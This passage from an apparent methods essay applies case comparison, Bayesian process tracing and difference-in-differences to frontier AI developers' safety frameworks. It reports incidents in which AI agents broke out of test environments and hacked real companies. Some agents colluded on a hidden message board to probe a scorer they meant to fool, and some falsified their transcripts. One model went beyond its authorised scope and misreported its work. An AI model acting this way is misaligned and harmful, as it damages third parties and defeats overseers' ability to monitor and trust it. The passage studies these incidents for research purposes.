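| Anthropic | April 2026 at the earliest | its own review, from July 23 | July 30 | 141,006 |
| OpenAI | not stated | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 | none |
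| Meta | not stated | Irregular told it | August 5 | none |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular told it in late July | September 18 | none |

The companies' own statements support most of the table. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations over six runs and attributes them to a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the connection open. OpenAI (2026) describes a "testing-environment misconfiguration" at Irregular and says Irregular had mentioned related incidents at other labs in the same environment. Meta also attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular and promised a full retrospective, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) gives the date of Meta's disclosure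 and identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

The evidence linking Google's incidents to those at other labs comes mainly from the evaluator, Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed three break-ins and said it had worked with its testing partner on changes. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues were behind the incidents at the other labs.

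OpenAI therefore belongs in the table, but only for this one event. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't belong, because OpenAI's models got out of a different test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. The two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's tests don't belong either, because the Institute had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction between the Institute's tests and Irregular's.

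The events may have less in common than the phrase "same issue" suggests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces them all to a single evaluation scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real internet domain. OpenAI describes such a coincidence, and so does Anthropic for the most serious of its three incidents. Press accounts of the Google case mention one too. But Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Most likely, all the events involved the open connection, but only some involved a matching name.

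In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and the company noticed them in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic's row in the table leaves this incident out because unintended internet access alone doesn't show that an event happened in Irregular's environment.

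### What the four companies had in common

The shared environment holds part of the exposure constant across companies. Each company's models worked on the same kind of task for the same evaluator, with an unintended internet connection. Anthropic and OpenAI also say that the models' instructions ruled out internet access and that the models ran with reduced safeguards.

Researchers using the method of agreement look for possible causes among the factors that all the cases share. The four companies all had an open connection, but they also all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have published a safety framework, so the method alone can't show which of these factors was the cause. Researchers can identify the connection as the likely cause only because they know that a model can't break into a distant company's systems without some path to them.

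An open connection wasn't sufficient for a break-in, either. Irregular puts incidents at "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations". The connection made a break-in possible, but chance, the scenario and the model's behaviour determined whether one happened. Lieberson's objection applies fully to causes of this kind.

The number of runs may be the most important thing that the environment doesn't hold constant. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. If another developer's models behaved exactly like Anthropic's but Irregular ran them only 10,000 times, the expected number of such runs would be 0.43. Assuming runs were independent, there would be a 65 percent chance of seeing none, which would make that developer look safer than Anthropic.

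Even Anthropic's denominator is wrong for this comparison. It is the 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them took place in Irregular's environment. If a tenth did, the rate there was about one in 2,350. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking. Dividing by that number would make Claude look thousands of times safer, even though its behaviour would be the same.

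The models' capabilities differed as well. Irregular says that most frontier models could easily have exploited the real site, but also that the incidents usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. A weaker model might have had no incidents only because it failed long before that point.

The four companies' models also seem to have behaved differently once they had reached real systems. Google says that its model stopped in each case when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 continued after recognising this, that Mythos 5 talked itself back into believing it was in a simulation, and that a newer research model stopped. Anthropic notes that this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that it wasn't a controlled comparison. Each model worked on a different scenario, so either the model or the scenario could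 explain the difference. Even if age had nothing to do with behaviour, three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six.

Google's model and Opus 4.7 both seem to have encountered a fictional company with a real company's name, but it is uncertain how closely the cases match. Google has not said which version of Gemini was involved, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, and the account of when the model stopped is Google's own. Someone reading the transcript also has to judge whether a model "recognises" a real target, and two companies may judge this differently.

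### Detection and disclosure

The comparison supports firmer conclusions about how the companies found and reported the incidents. None of the four noticed the break-ins as they happened. Anthropic found its three only by reviewing old transcripts, which it began to do two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It identified them within a day, told Irregular on July 27, and went public on July 30. The other three companies learned of theirs from Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four, but Anthropic says it told Irregular first. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

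This is a clear case of interference between firms. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted a second developer to search its records, and that search apparently led to the discovery of incidents at three companies, including OpenAI. Without the disclosure, the incidents in the table might all still be unknown, so they can't be treated as four independent observations of how well developers detect problems.

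Disclosure varied much more than detection. Anthropic published six days after identifying its incidents, and OpenAI six days after hearing from Irregular. Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks after learning of them, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. According to The Tribune, Google thought the event didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped by itself. The companies evidently had different thresholds for going public, and a count of public incidents partly measures them.

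The delay could easily have ruined a comparison. Google's models had broken into three companies in May, but a researcher applying the method of difference in early August might have chosen Google as the similar firm without an incident, and then looked for whatever it did better than OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Lieberson also listed accurate measurement among the assumptions of Mill's methods. With only one control firm, a single wrong entry reverses the result.

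Other entries in the table may still be wrong. Martin (2026), reporting for the news site The Record in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular whether the flaw had affected any other clients. The company wouldn't say, and Google's case became public six weeks later. All four firms are in the table because they had an incident, so the table has the problem that Geddes described.

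OpenAI and Meta have the fewest incidents in the table, with one each, and Anthropic and Google have the most, with three each. This ranking could reflect safety, the number of tests, the quality of the logs or the effort spent searching them, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these factors. Anthropic, for example, published the most detail, and it found the January incident only because it kept looking.

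The explanations of what went wrong also suggest different practices. Meta blamed Irregular's configuration, while Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Anthropic thinks either side could have made the incidents less likely by checking for internet access before the tests or monitoring the logs during them.

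Irregular's other clients could help to show whether such checks work. The most useful comparison would be a client that used the same environment, checked the connection beforehand and had no incident. Irregular could publish, for each client and model, how many runs had a live connection, how many reached outside systems and what the client had checked. At present, as one critic told The Record, an outside reader has no way to show that anything in Irregular's account is false.

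METR's investigation will improve the evidence on Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR will have broad access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. Similar access at the other three companies would show whether they had undiscovered incidents.

Ranking the models would still require a new test. An evaluator could run every model through the same scenarios the same number of times, with a simulated internet in place of the real one. But break-ins are so rare that the test would have to be very large. By the earlier calculation, detecting a halving of the rate takes about 70 incidents. If one model's rate is one run in 10,000 and another's is half that, the test would need about 470,000 runs of each. Counting every attempt to contact something outside the assigned network, successful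 or not, would probably give the evaluator far more events.

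## Tracing causes inside a single case

Comparisons between firms need many observations because they leave out how each outcome came about. With process tracing, a researcher can study a single developer by testing rival explanations of one event against evidence of how it unfolded, such as internal messages, test results and the order in which people made decisions.

In August 2026 OpenAI held back work on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, and in September it shelved the planned release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company has had a written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, since December 2023. The case is useful because, if OpenAI wouldn't have made these decisions without the framework, it is at least one example of a written policy changing what a developer did.

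### The four tests

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts predictions by two properties. A prediction is certain if the evidence must turn up whenever the explanation is true, and unique if no rival explanation predicts it. A prediction can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, which gives four tests.

Imagine that a developer postpones a release by a month, and a researcher suspects that an outside tester's report was the cause.

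A *straw-in-the-wind* test is neither certain nor unique. Finding that the chief executive had praised the tester in an interview would make the explanation slightly more plausible. But executives praise testers for many reasons, and they can act on a report without praising anyone.

A *hoop* test is certain but not unique, which means an explanation must pass it to survive, but passing doesn't confirm the explanation. For example, if the report caused the company to postpone the release, it must have reached the company before the decision. Arriving a week after the decision would rule it out as the cause, but arriving a week before would still leave it as only one of many things that happened before the decision.

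A *smoking-gun* test is unique but not certain. Suppose the release manager emailed the engineers on the day of the decision to say that the launch had to move because of the tester's findings. Such an email would be hard to explain if the report had played no part. Not finding one would weaken the hypothesis only slightly, since managers settle many things in conversation.

A *doubly decisive* test is both certain and unique. Suppose the company requires anyone who moves a launch date to log the reason, and the researcher can verify that the entries are honest. An entry naming the report would confirm the explanation, and any other entry would refute it. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, notes that such evidence is rarely available.

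The political scientist David Collier points out that the same evidence can be used in different tests, depending on what the researcher already knows. If managers at this company routinely blame outsiders for delays, the email is only straw-in-the-wind evidence.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Andrew Bennett (2008), in *Process Tracing: A Bayesian Perspective*, connected the tests to Bayes' rule, which also covers evidence that falls between the four types:

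posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are how much more probable the explanation is than its rival before the researcher sees the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the rival is true. These invented probabilities show how the tests differ.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | If the rival is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
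|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.98 | 0.02 | 49 | 0.02 |

Suppose the researcher starts out thinking there is a 25 percent chance that the report caused the postponement, which is odds of 1 to 3. The report turns out to have arrived before the decision, and the researcher finds the manager's email. The posterior odds are

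1/3 × 1.96 × 15 = 9.8,

or a probability of 91 percent. If the researcher searches for the email and doesn't find it, the odds are 1/3 × 1.96 × 0.71 = 0.47, or 32 percent. So passing the hoop test and failing to find a smoking gun leaves the researcher about where they started.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we assume that a given explanation is true. A second email from the same manager repeating the reason the next day would add almost nothing, because the manager would repeat it whether it was true or a lie.

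Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman (2022), in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference*, advise researchers to suppose that each explanation is true in turn, and to ask which one would make the evidence less surprising. They also insist that the explanations be mutually exclusive. "The framework caused it" and "the breach caused it" are not, because both could have contributed. The researcher has to reword them, for example as "OpenAI would not have done it without the framework" and "the breach alone would have been enough".

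### OpenAI's decisions and their possible causes

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response to the mid-July breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

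On August 6, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model in the Critical category and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

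In a new incident on September 20, an agent in training got through a flaw in the network's controls and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI reported this on September 25 and then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models. Three days later, news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Four explanations are worth testing, and they predict different things.

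| Explanation | Prediction for August | Prediction for September |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Restrictions follow the threshold finding and single out Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra fails a standard that OpenAI had set before testing it |
| Incidents | Restrictions follow the breach and cover the models and systems that failed | OpenAI holds back new models whatever their test results |
| Government pressure | Officials approach OpenAI before it decides, and the terms match their requests | The same |
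| Commercial reasons | The delay saves computing power or helps sales | The model is too costly to run or too poor to sell |

### The restrictions on Astra in August

The framework probably didn't cause the two-week training pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on August 18, so it should have begun by about August 4, two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI also says the pause came after the breach and that it used the time to harden its training systems. Early test results may have worried the company before August 6, so the dates don't quite rule out the framework as a cause, but that explanation comes close to failing this hoop test.

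The extra restrictions on Astra, however, suggest that the breach alone did not drive the decision. OpenAI monitors training runs and evaluations that involve tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. After the finding on Astra, it added a requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools. Yet the models in the July test that led to the breach included GPT-5.6 Sol but not Astra. If the breach alone had driven the decision, the models involved in it should have received the strictest treatment. This evidence is imperfect, because OpenAI also applied its strictest security requirements to other cyber-related work.

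The test results therefore seem to have mattered, but managers could have reacted to them without a written policy. Suppose a researcher starts with three equally likely explanations for the extra restrictions.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance that the extra restrictions single out Astra | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would not have acted without the framework | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |
| The breach alone was enough | 33% | 0.2 | 11% |
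| Managers would have acted on the test results anyway | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |

The evidence counts heavily against the breach, but it can't separate the framework from the managers' own judgement, because both predict it equally well.

The framework's wording is weak evidence that the rule caused the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI adopted that text in April 2025, so it didn't write the rule to fit the decision. Managers with no rule to follow might have delayed the release without changing internal work. If the match between rule and action is twice as likely under the framework as under either rival explanation, the framework's probability rises to 62 percent. But the people who wrote the rule may have been recording their own judgement,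 in which case they would have acted the same way without it. The match would then not be evidence for either explanation, and the probability would stay at 44 percent. OpenAI also acted when it merely couldn't rule out the Critical level, which suggests that it was doing more than applying the rule as written.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. If that description came from OpenAI, it adds little evidence that the framework caused the slowdown.

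The public record contains almost no sign of government pressure. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, but an official who had pressured the company in private might have said the same, so the statement is only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence. A legal motive is harder to rule out because California can fine developers for violating their frameworks. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to its obligations under Californian and European law. If OpenAI followed its policy partly because breaking it had become illegal, the policy and the law jointly caused the decision.

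OpenAI's shortage of computing power can't be the commercial reason for its August decision, because the shortage came from people using Astra after its release. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The new safeguards also used computing power, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running whatever it monitors. Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, since announcing that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises it.

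### The shelved release in September

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* didn't identify.

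*Taking terminology and timing seriously*, a paper on case-study methods, calls this kind of evidence a *confession*. People who took part in a decision know things that nobody else does, but they also have reasons to present it favourably. Jain's account is more believable because it is specific and includes an awkward detail. The model had improved in that it was less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

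Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show which motive mattered. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is unsafe, but it is also a bad product, and customers might have complained or left. Poor test results are about as likely under the commercial explanation as under the safety explanation, so they don't help distinguish between them. The timing is slightly more informative. OpenAI gave up the launch a day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially valuable. That makes ordinary commercial motives less plausible, although a company that expected hard questions at the conference might have preferred to answer them early.

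The framework could have blocked the release on one ground, since *Path to Astra* lists unauthorised actions by the model among the risks that safeguards have to cover at the Critical level. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as capable as its predecessor, a tendency to exceed its authority was a problem under the framework too. But in August OpenAI had announced that it now demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour during training and needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. The standard that the model failed to meet may therefore stem more from the Hugging Face breach than from the April 2025 policy.

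The September 20 incident could also have contributed. OpenAI told reporters that the model involved wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, which removes the most direct link. But the incident could still have had an indirect effect, because a company that has just stopped most work on its strongest models may judge a borderline test result more severely. The incident is the obvious explanation for the training halt itself, since the halt came within days and OpenAI said it would last until further precautions were in place.

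OpenAI has described these decisions several times since October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, says the company holds back models "like GPT‑6.1 Astra" when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. On November 30, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September halt as a reason for common standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, links the same halt to a series of security incidents. By November OpenAI was campaigning for shared standards, so it had good reason to present its pauses as acts of caution that put it at a disadvantage, whatever had caused them. These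 later statements are therefore weak evidence about the cause, with a likelihood ratio close to one.

Internal records could settle much of this. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If OpenAI wrote down a pass mark before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and the advisory group recommended against release because the model missed it, the case for the framework explanation would be strong. If OpenAI set the pass mark after the results came in, that explanation fails a hoop test.

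### What investigators learned inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach shows how much such records can add. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that include their written reasoning.

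OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Outsiders could see the attack but not the motive. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), earlier public accounts described the agents as looking for answers or cheating to finish the test. METR distinguished two possible motives within that explanation. The agents may have wanted to steal the answers, or to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

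The message board provided a hoop test for the explanation that the agents attacked to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, and days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden code for any of their tasks. They already had the answers, so this motive explains the attack poorly.

The agents' written reasoning provided the missing motive. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the code improperly. They warned newcomers not to look at the code, in case it spoiled their record. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer.

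The belief was false. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they had. An investigator who knew only how the scorer worked would have seen no reason for the agents to attack Hugging Face for information about it. The explanation depends on the agents' false belief, which only the internal transcripts recorded.

Caution is still needed because written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of those it checked. There was so much text that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The 700 agents may also have had different motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a discussion of the report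 on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

The investigators didn't examine OpenAI's own decisions, and the company's planned remedies and internal investigation were outside their scope. Even this unusual access therefore provides no direct evidence on whether the framework caused the pauses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether specific training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address that cause. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

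A company can also test counterfactuals that outsiders cannot. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitoring switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems.

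The September incident shows how long it can take to act on an alarm. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, a person began to review the alert three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. A response that slow in July would still have left more than 27 hours to spare. The replay can't show how the agents would have reacted to being stopped, and OpenAI had already studied the replayed incident when it designed the system.

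The September sequence is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had the monitoring in place before the incident. If the company's timings are right, an alert led to a review, which led to the end of the run. It is unclear how soon someone would have noticed without the alert.

### Objections to the method

The most common complaint is that the probabilities are subjective. Nobody can measure how often a company without a framework would have restricted Astra, so the numbers above are guesses. Stating them at least shows where two people disagree. A reader who accepts the 62 percent figure for August believes that a match between rule and action is twice as likely if the rule mattered, while someone who stays at 44 percent believes that the rule only recorded what managers already thought. They can then look for evidence on that point, such as a meeting in which someone argued for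 continuing the work and lost because of the framework. If slightly different guesses would change the conclusion, the evidence is too weak to support it.

Researchers also depend on records the firm controls. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. But METR also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls. One commenter on LessWrong objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

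Selective release can ruin even a smoking gun. In the earlier example, an email naming the tester's report had a likelihood ratio of 15. Suppose the company has ten independent emails about the postponement and releases whichever one it likes. The chance that at least one of them names the report is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97 percent

if the report was the cause, and

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18 percent

if it wasn't. The ratio falls to about 5. With a hundred emails it falls to 1.15, which is weaker than a straw in the wind. The researcher therefore needs the whole set of emails, or at least a say in which ones to read. Records that people wrote before they expected an inquiry deserve more weight than later statements, and so do records that embarrass the company. Firms can adapt to this as well. Once managers know that investigators will read their messages, they may start writing for them, or stop writing things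 down.

The last objection is that the analyst may stop at the first satisfying explanation. "OpenAI had a rule, the rule applied, and OpenAI obeyed it" is tidy enough that a researcher might never check when the training pause began. The account of agents hunting for answers was equally plausible until someone read the message board. The best protection is to write down every explanation and its predictions before examining the record, then search as hard for evidence against the favourite as for evidence supporting it. A second analyst can also be assigned to defend a rival explanation. These steps don't help if nobody has thought of the correct explanation, and a Bayesian calculation will still divide all the probability among the listed ones.

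### From one decision to an average effect

With better records, process tracing could show with near certainty whether the framework affected OpenAI's decisions, but not how often frameworks change what developers do.

Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs (2015) show in *Mixing Methods* how to combine evidence from inside cases with comparisons across them. They sort cases into four types: the practice causes the outcome, the practice prevents it, the outcome happens regardless, or the outcome never happens. OpenAI had a framework and held back its model, so it must belong to either the first type, in which the framework caused the decision, or the third, in which the company would have held back anyway. Clues from inside the company help to decide between these, and the answer then changes the estimate of how common each type is among developers.

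A single case changes the estimate only a little. Suppose a researcher considers every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely for the share of developers whose frameworks would make the difference. The researcher then picks one developer at random and establishes beyond doubt that its framework made the difference. The expected share rises from 50 to 67 percent, but the 95 percent interval still runs from 16 to 99 percent. OpenAI also wasn't picked at random, since it attracted attention because it had held back a model.

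Even if OpenAI's framework had caused both decisions, how much harm they prevented would depend on what Astra would have done with weaker safeguards and what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if customers had used it. OpenAI could estimate part of this by running the shelved model and a released version on the same simulated tasks and counting how often each exceeded its authority.

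## Firms that adopted the same policy at different times

Process tracing works within a single case. To estimate an average effect across firms, a researcher can take advantage of developers having published their safety frameworks at different times. The researcher compares each firm's record before and after publication, and uses firms without a framework to estimate what else changed over the same period. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

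### Two firms and two periods

With one firm that adopts a framework and one that doesn't, the estimate is

(adopter after − adopter before) − (other firm after − other firm before).

Suppose the adopter had 20 incidents in the year before its framework and 16 in the year after, while the other firm went from 8 to 10. The estimated effect is (16 − 20) − (10 − 8) = −6. Comparing the two firms in the second year alone would suggest that the framework added six incidents. Comparing the adopter only with its own past would give −4 and miss the general rise. Subtracting one change from the other removes any lasting difference between the firms, such as the adopter running more agents in both years.

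The method needs the parallel-trends assumption: without the framework, the adopter's incidents would have changed by the same amount as the other firm's. In the notation of potential outcomes,

estimate = effect on the adopter + (adopter's change in Y(0) − other firm's change in Y(0)),

and the assumption is that the bracket equals zero. The two firms can have very different levels of Y(0), as long as those levels move together.

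The estimate depends on whether, without the framework, the adopter's incidents would have risen by the same number as the other firm's or by the same percentage. The other firm's incidents rose by two, which is 25 percent. If the adopter's would have risen by two, to 22, the framework prevented six incidents. If they would have risen by 25 percent, to 25, it prevented nine. Firms that start from different levels can't have parallel trends on both scales unless nothing changes, and the data don't show which scale is right.

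Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call the parallel trends assumption "fundamentally untestable", because it concerns outcomes that nobody observes. Researchers can still check whether the groups moved in parallel before the policy. Callaway and Sant'Anna estimated that minimum wage increases in American states between 2001 and 2007 reduced teenage employment. When they ran this check, they found evidence against parallel trends, even after adjusting for observed differences, and they advised readers to treat the estimate with care.

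Developers have hardly any data from before they adopted their policies to check. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, only six months before its framework, and there are no comparable incident counts for the industry from that time.

### When each firm adopted

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Seoul commitments, made the same month, gave companies until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish one. METR's August 2024 comparison covered three frameworks, and its March 2025 edition covered twelve. The December 2025 edition covers the same twelve companies, so the wave of adoption was over by early 2025.

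The dates determine how long each firm can serve as an untreated comparison for Anthropic.

| Comparison firm | Its own first framework | Months available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| xAI | February 2025 (a draft) | 17 |
| Mistral | none by June 2026 | 33 |

OpenAI is the firm most similar to Anthropic, but it can serve as a comparison for only three months, the shortest period of any firm. That is probably too short for a new policy to change anything, since a company has to build the tests and train staff before the policy affects any model.

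### Why earlier adopters make bad controls

A researcher who runs out of untreated firms might keep using OpenAI as a control after December 2023 because its status no longer changes. A hypothetical example with two firms shows how this can go wrong. The early adopter publishes its framework after period 1, and the late adopter publishes after period 2. Without frameworks, each firm would have had ten incidents in every period.

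| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Late adopter | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Between periods 1 and 2, the late adopter is a proper control, and the estimate is (9 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −1, which is correct. Between periods 2 and 3, the late adopter is the firm that changes its policy, and the early adopter becomes the control:

(9 − 10) − (7 − 9) = +1.

Adoption lowered incidents at both firms. The late adopter's incidents fell by one, while the early adopter's fell by two because its framework was still taking effect. The calculation treats the early adopter's fall as the change the late adopter would have seen without the framework, so the framework seems to have added an incident.

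When firms adopt a policy at different times, the standard regression gives every firm and every period its own baseline and estimates one coefficient for having the policy. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects regression. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the coefficient is a weighted average of many two-group comparisons, including some in which the control is a group that already has the policy. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains this result, and *What Do We Get from Two-Way Fixed Effects Regressions?* (2021) derives the same average in a different way.

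For the two firms above, the regression weights the −1 and the +1 equally, so the coefficient is exactly zero. The true effects were −1 and −3 at the early adopter and −1 at the late one, an average of −1.7. Written in terms of those effects, the coefficient is

1 × (−1) − ½ × (−3) + ½ × (−1) = 0.

The early adopter's largest benefit has a negative weight in the coefficient, so if its framework had cut incidents further, to five in period 3, the coefficient would have been +1.

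How much the negative weights matter depends on the data. According to *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), they do no harm if each group's effect stays constant after adoption, though the survey describes that assumption as often implausible. It also reanalyses data on divorce laws in American states. In the first ten years of those data, excluding states that had the law throughout, comparisons with an already-treated state have a total weight of only 0.06, compared with 0.5 in the two-firm example. Developers without a framework soon became scarce, unlike states without the law.

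### What the newer estimators need

Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period. For firms that adopted in period g, the effect in period t is

(their change from period g − 1 to period t) − (the same change at firms still untreated in period t).

The researcher then averages these effects, for example by how long firms have had the policy. No already-treated firm ever serves as a control.

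In the two-firm example, this gives −1 for the early adopter in period 2. It gives no estimate for period 3, because both firms have a framework by then. The newer estimators therefore avoid a wrong estimate but sometimes can't replace it with a correct one. Adding a third firm with no framework and ten incidents in every period would make it possible to estimate the other two effects, as (7 − 10) − 0 = −3 and (9 − 10) − 0 = −1.

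Callaway and Sant'Anna's method ideally uses firms that never adopt the policy as controls. If every firm eventually adopts, firms that haven't adopted yet can serve as controls, but only until the last one adopts. Having few adopters also makes the uncertainty hard to measure, for the reasons given in the discussion of small samples. Alvarez and Ferman (2023), in *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, adapt earlier solutions to staggered adoption. They show that the estimate is right on average, but that adding controls doesn't remove the error from chance events affecting the adopters. Their method uses the variation among firms that never adopt to estimate how large that error could be, and it needs many such firms.

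### Synthetic control

When no single firm is a good match for the adopter, a weighted average of several may be. The untreated firms form the donor pool. The researcher chooses weights that are zero or positive and add up to one, so that the average follows the adopter's outcomes as closely as possible before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap that opens afterwards:

effect in period t = adopter's outcome − Σ (weight of donor j × outcome of donor j).

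In this invented example, the adopter publishes its framework after year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Donor P | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Donor Q | 16 | 18 | 20 | 24 |
| Donor R | 20 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| ¾ P + ¼ Q | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16.5 |

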